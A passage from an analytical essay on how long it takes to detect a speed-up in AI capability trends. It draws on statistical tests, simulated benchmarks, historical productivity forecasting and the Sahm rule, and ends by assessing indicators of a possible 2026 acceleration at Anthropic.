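These are average results. If the analyst announces a speed-up whenever the new slope is at least two standard errors above the old one, a real doubling will fall short of that threshold about a third of the time after four months and about 4% of the time after six.

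A speed-up half as large takes roughly 60% longer to establish. More frequent releases help only modestly, because the precision of a slope estimate depends mostly on how far apart the first and last readings are. Monthly releases would raise the six-month result for a doubling from 3.7 to 4.4 standard errors.

Repeated checking, like searching over many dates, makes false alarms more likely, so it requires a higher threshold and lengthens the wait. Six independent checks at a threshold of two standard errors would produce at least one false alarm 13% of the time. Raising the threshold to three standard errors makes false alarms much rarer but delays detection by two months, from four months to six for the doubling and from eight to ten for the smaller speed-up.

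Correlated errors matter more over longer periods. If neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error hardly changes at six months, because errors shared by all four releases move the line up or down without tilting it. At twelve months, the standard error is 24% larger. The smaller speed-up then takes twelve months instead of ten to exceed three standard errors.

The analyst could save time by assuming that the new line starts where the old one ended. A doubling would then reach 3.7 standard errors after four months. But a one-off jump, which a single strong model such as Mythos Preview could produce, would look like a steeper slope.

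### A test on simulated benchmarks

Real capability scores come from incomplete benchmark results, which adds another source of error. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested how quickly the method behind the ECI could detect an acceleration under those conditions. It simulated AI capability growing at a steady rate and then two, four or eight times as fast, while new benchmarks kept getting harder at the original pace.

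In the example settings, 600 models appear over ten years, alongside 30 benchmarks. Each model is tested on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the simulation discards scores below 5% or above 95%. The detection program must use only the remaining scores to reconstruct each model's capability, identify the frontier models, estimate a breakpoint and compare the slopes on either side.

With moderate noise, the program detected a doubling within two to three months when every model sped up. Noise affected the delay most. Raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made little difference. The paper's main text and appendix list different settings for these experiments, so the exact delays deserve less weight than the finding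 that noise has a large effect.

The simulation detected the change sooner than the worked example partly because it had about 60 models a year instead of six. Its detection rule also had the 38% false-alarm rate mentioned earlier. If the pace doubled in one period out of ten and the rule caught every doubling, it would still raise more than three false alarms for every correct one.

The rule can also miss real changes. On historical data, it put a breakpoint in April 2024, after which capability grew 1.95 times as fast as before. The researchers had set a threshold of 2, so a strict reading would report no acceleration. If the true ratio is exactly 2, the estimate will fall below the threshold about half the time, however much data the analyst collects. A threshold of 1.5 would catch more real doublings but raise even more false alarms.

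### The productivity revival of the 1990s

Economists now agree that growth in US output per hour picked up around 1995. *How Does the FOMC Learn About Economic Revolutions?* (Anderson and Kliesen, 2011) describes why few saw it at the time. The productivity figures published in 1995 and 1996 showed no acceleration. In its 1996 report, the president's Council of Economic Advisers projected that output per hour would grow by 1.2% a year until the end of 2002, slightly below the average since 1973.

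*Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) collected the forecasts that economists published at the start of each year. The table gives the forecasters' estimates of long-run productivity growth, in percent a year.

| Forecaster | 1995 | 1997 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
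| Council of Economic Advisers | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

Two years after the break, all three estimates were unchanged or lower. The largest revisions came in 2000, when statisticians had also changed how they measured output. Even then, some economists thought a strong business cycle explained the growth. The 2001 recession removed much of the doubt, because productivity usually falls in a recession but rose in this one.

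The slowdown of the 1970s took about as long to recognise. The Council of Economic Advisers estimated long-run growth at 2.8% in 1970 and 2.4% in 1974, and did not lower its estimate to 1.5% until 1979.

Given the noise in the data, we would expect a lag of several years. Edge and colleagues note that the standard deviation of yearly productivity growth is about as large as the two shifts. Averaging growth over n years divides the standard error by √n. A shift of one standard deviation therefore takes four years to reach two standard errors and nine years to reach three.

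Edge and colleagues found that a simple formula closely reproduces how the forecasts changed:

new estimate = old estimate + λ × (latest growth − old estimate)

For yearly data, λ is set at 0.115. If growth permanently rises by 1 percentage point, a forecaster using this formula raises the estimate by 0.12 points after one year and by a total of 0.46 points after five. A larger λ would speed up recognition but would also make the estimate react more to ordinary good and bad years.

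Slow learning also makes interest rates a weaker early warning. If investors recognised a lasting acceleration immediately, long-term rates should jump. But in Edge and colleagues' model, investors who learn at the forecasters' pace push rates up only gradually, which matches the late 1990s.

The lag would be much shorter for a large economic take-off. The shifts in the 1970s and 1990s were about 1.5 percentage points. If productivity growth rose from 2% to 10%, the change would be more than five times the usual scatter and would stand out in the first year's figures. A rebound from a deep slump could briefly look similar, but a second year of data would usually distinguish the two. A gradual take-off would be hard to recognise in its early stage, when growth has risen by only a percentage point or two.

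### What formal tests could add

The delay remained even with formal tests. Edge and colleagues tested for a single break using data up to 2003, eight years after the acceleration began. For businesses outside farming, the p-value was about 10%, too high to reject a constant growth rate by the usual standard. When they included farms, it fell to about 1%, so whether the break was statistically significant depended on which of two closely related series they used.

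In *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, Hansen (2001) used a narrower series, productivity in durable-goods manufacturing. It had about 650 monthly readings, from March 1947 to April 2001, according to Quantargo's *US Labor Productivity*. Hansen tested for a break at an unknown date and estimated confidence intervals for the break dates.

Such tests can show that growth changed in this part of manufacturing and roughly when, but not whether the rest of the economy had changed, which was the main dispute. Robert Gordon, a prominent sceptic, argued at the time that productivity had not accelerated in nearly 90% of the economy. He later raised his estimate of the national trend in productivity growth from 1.85% in 1999 to 2.5% in 2003.

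Combining several series might have made the change recognisable sooner. In theory, output, pay and consumption per hour share a long-run trend, so Kahn and Rich (2003), in *Tracking the New Economy*, used all three to estimate the probability that the economy had entered a period of high growth. Productivity data alone were inconclusive. With all three series, the probability passed 90% on data up to the first quarter of 1999, a year before most forecasters made their largest revisions.

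Kahn and Rich say their method would have detected the change within one quarter. They measure that lag from their own retrospective estimate, which puts the change in 1997 or 1998. The lag is more than three years if measured from the usual date of 1995. They also used revised figures and parameters estimated from data up to 2002, which nobody had in 1999. Even so, the method gave several false alarms after 1973, mostly during recoveries from recessions.

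Economists took five years to recognise the acceleration, and by then about half of the period of fast growth was over. Jorgenson, Ho and Samuels, in a book from the Cato Institute, date the revival from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s.

### Estimates made at the end of a series

The end-point problem of the Hodrick-Prescott filter also affects other methods of estimating a trend. Orphanides and van Norden (2001), in *The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time*, measured the size of the errors in estimates of the output gap, the difference between an economy's output and its trend. For each quarter from the mid-1960s to 1997, they applied eight methods to the figures available at the time, then compared the results with estimates from data published in 2000.

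The revisions were about as large as the gaps themselves. For five of the eight methods, the first estimate put output on the wrong side of its trend more than 40% of the time. For one quarter of 1975, for example, a straight trend line first indicated a deep recession, but the same method later put output roughly on trend.

Official revisions to the output figures caused only a small part of this error. Orphanides and van Norden removed the effect of revisions by using the final figures, cut off at each date. Most of the error remained, so it came from the end-point problem. Adding inflation data did not make the models more reliable. It supplied more information, but the models then had more parameters to estimate from the same short history.

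One of the eight methods allowed for the productivity slowdown of 1973. Orphanides and van Norden included that break only from 1977 onwards, because a reasonable economist would not have included it earlier. Formal break tests gave similar timing. Inserting the 1973 break into a forecast made in 1974 uses knowledge that forecasters did not have then.

AI indices have the same end-point problem. If publishers kept every edition of an index, analysts could repeat this comparison and measure how much later editions usually revise the first estimates of AI trends.

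### Rules and judgement

A rule fixed in advance stops an analyst from choosing the test after seeing the data. The economist Claudia Sahm proposed a well-known example in 2019 to trigger government payments to households in a recession. The Sahm rule signals a recession when the three-month average unemployment rate is at least 0.5 percentage points above its lowest value in the previous year.

The Sahm rule would have signalled a recession in early 2008, months before the NBER committee announced in December 2008 that one had begun a year earlier. But Sahm designed the rule using data that included that recession, so this is not an independent test. The rule's first two signals after publication were correct in 2020 and apparently false in 2024, when unemployment rose but output kept growing.

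A similar rule for AI could compare the current best capability score with the best from six months earlier. In the worked example, the average gain is 7.5 points at the old pace and 15 at the doubled pace. A threshold of 11.25 points, halfway between them, would give a false alarm in about 4% of checks and miss a doubling equally often.

Such a rule would not distinguish a one-off jump from a faster slope. A jump of 5.8 points, the illustrative figure for September 2024, would raise the six-month gain to 13.3 points and trigger the rule. Requiring a large gain in two successive six-month periods would usually prevent this false alarm, because after a single jump the next gain would fall back to about 7.5 points. The rule would then take a year to trigger. The first period is enough for a warning, but decisions that are hard to reverse should wait for the second.

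A person exercising judgement can use evidence that no rule was designed to include. In the 1990s, Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, came to distrust the official productivity figures. According to Anderson and Kliesen, companies' accounts of their investment in computers and data for individual industries persuaded him that productivity was rising faster than the totals showed. Later revisions to the figures supported his view.

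However, one successful call does not show that judgement is reliable. In 1993, Gordon was already asking in *The Jobless Recovery* whether strong productivity and weak hiring signalled a new era. Two years later, forecasters still estimated that long-run growth was slow. People who announce a new era after every good year will eventually be right, and their false alarms are easy to forget. Recording forecasts and their dates makes it possible to count the false alarms as well as the successes.

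### Todd's five indicators

In spring 2026, after Mythos Preview appeared to break Anthropic's trend, Todd named five indicators to watch over the following three months. He gave a numerical expectation for the first and left the others open to interpretation.

| Indicator | What would suggest an acceleration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon | About 6 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes |
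| ECI scores of the next big models | Scores above the existing trend | Claude Fable 5 was on the trend and GPT-6 Astra about 1 point above it |
| Anthropic's revenue | Growth stays near tenfold a year instead of slowing to OpenAI's three- to fourfold | About 14-fold, annualised, from April to July |
| AI's effect on researchers' productivity | Better estimates that show a large effect | METR's assessment in November, with most of the evidence redacted |
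| Price of renting chips | Further increases | Unresolved after spring 2026 |

METR's result for Mythos Preview was an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, about half the six hours Todd expected, but it did not rule out an acceleration. Todd put the 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, at about one hour, and regarded a rise to six hours as six months of progress in two months. On the same logarithmic scale, a rise to 3 hours 6 minutes is nearly four months of progress in two months, although both models' horizons are uncertain.

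Todd also expected a 50% horizon of around 40 hours, far beyond the 16 hours that METR's tasks can measure reliably. Extending that limit is expensive. Lee calculates that timing one person on a single 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and METR would need many such tasks and people willing to spend a month on each. An acceleration can therefore push horizons beyond the range in which METR's tasks could detect it.

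The public ECI scores were clearer evidence against a doubling, since neither Fable 5 nor Astra was far enough above the trend to suggest one. Revenue suggested the opposite, since Anthropic's growth did not slow to OpenAI's old rate after Anthropic overtook OpenAI. However, the revenue figures are unaudited and cover only the first few months afterwards.

In the spring, Todd cited an estimate that AI made Anthropic's staff about 1.6 times as productive, which he thought would make progress about 1.2 times as fast. METR's central figures imply that the AI help added since October 2025 had made progress about 1.6 times as fast by October 2026. Todd's estimate may still have been right, because the dates and baselines differ, but the comparison suggests that the effect had grown by the autumn.

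At the end of Todd's three months, no one could have told from these indicators whether an acceleration had begun. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's pace had risen 1.9-fold. That was about thirteen months after the breakpoint used in the estimate, and METR needed access to unreleased models to make it.
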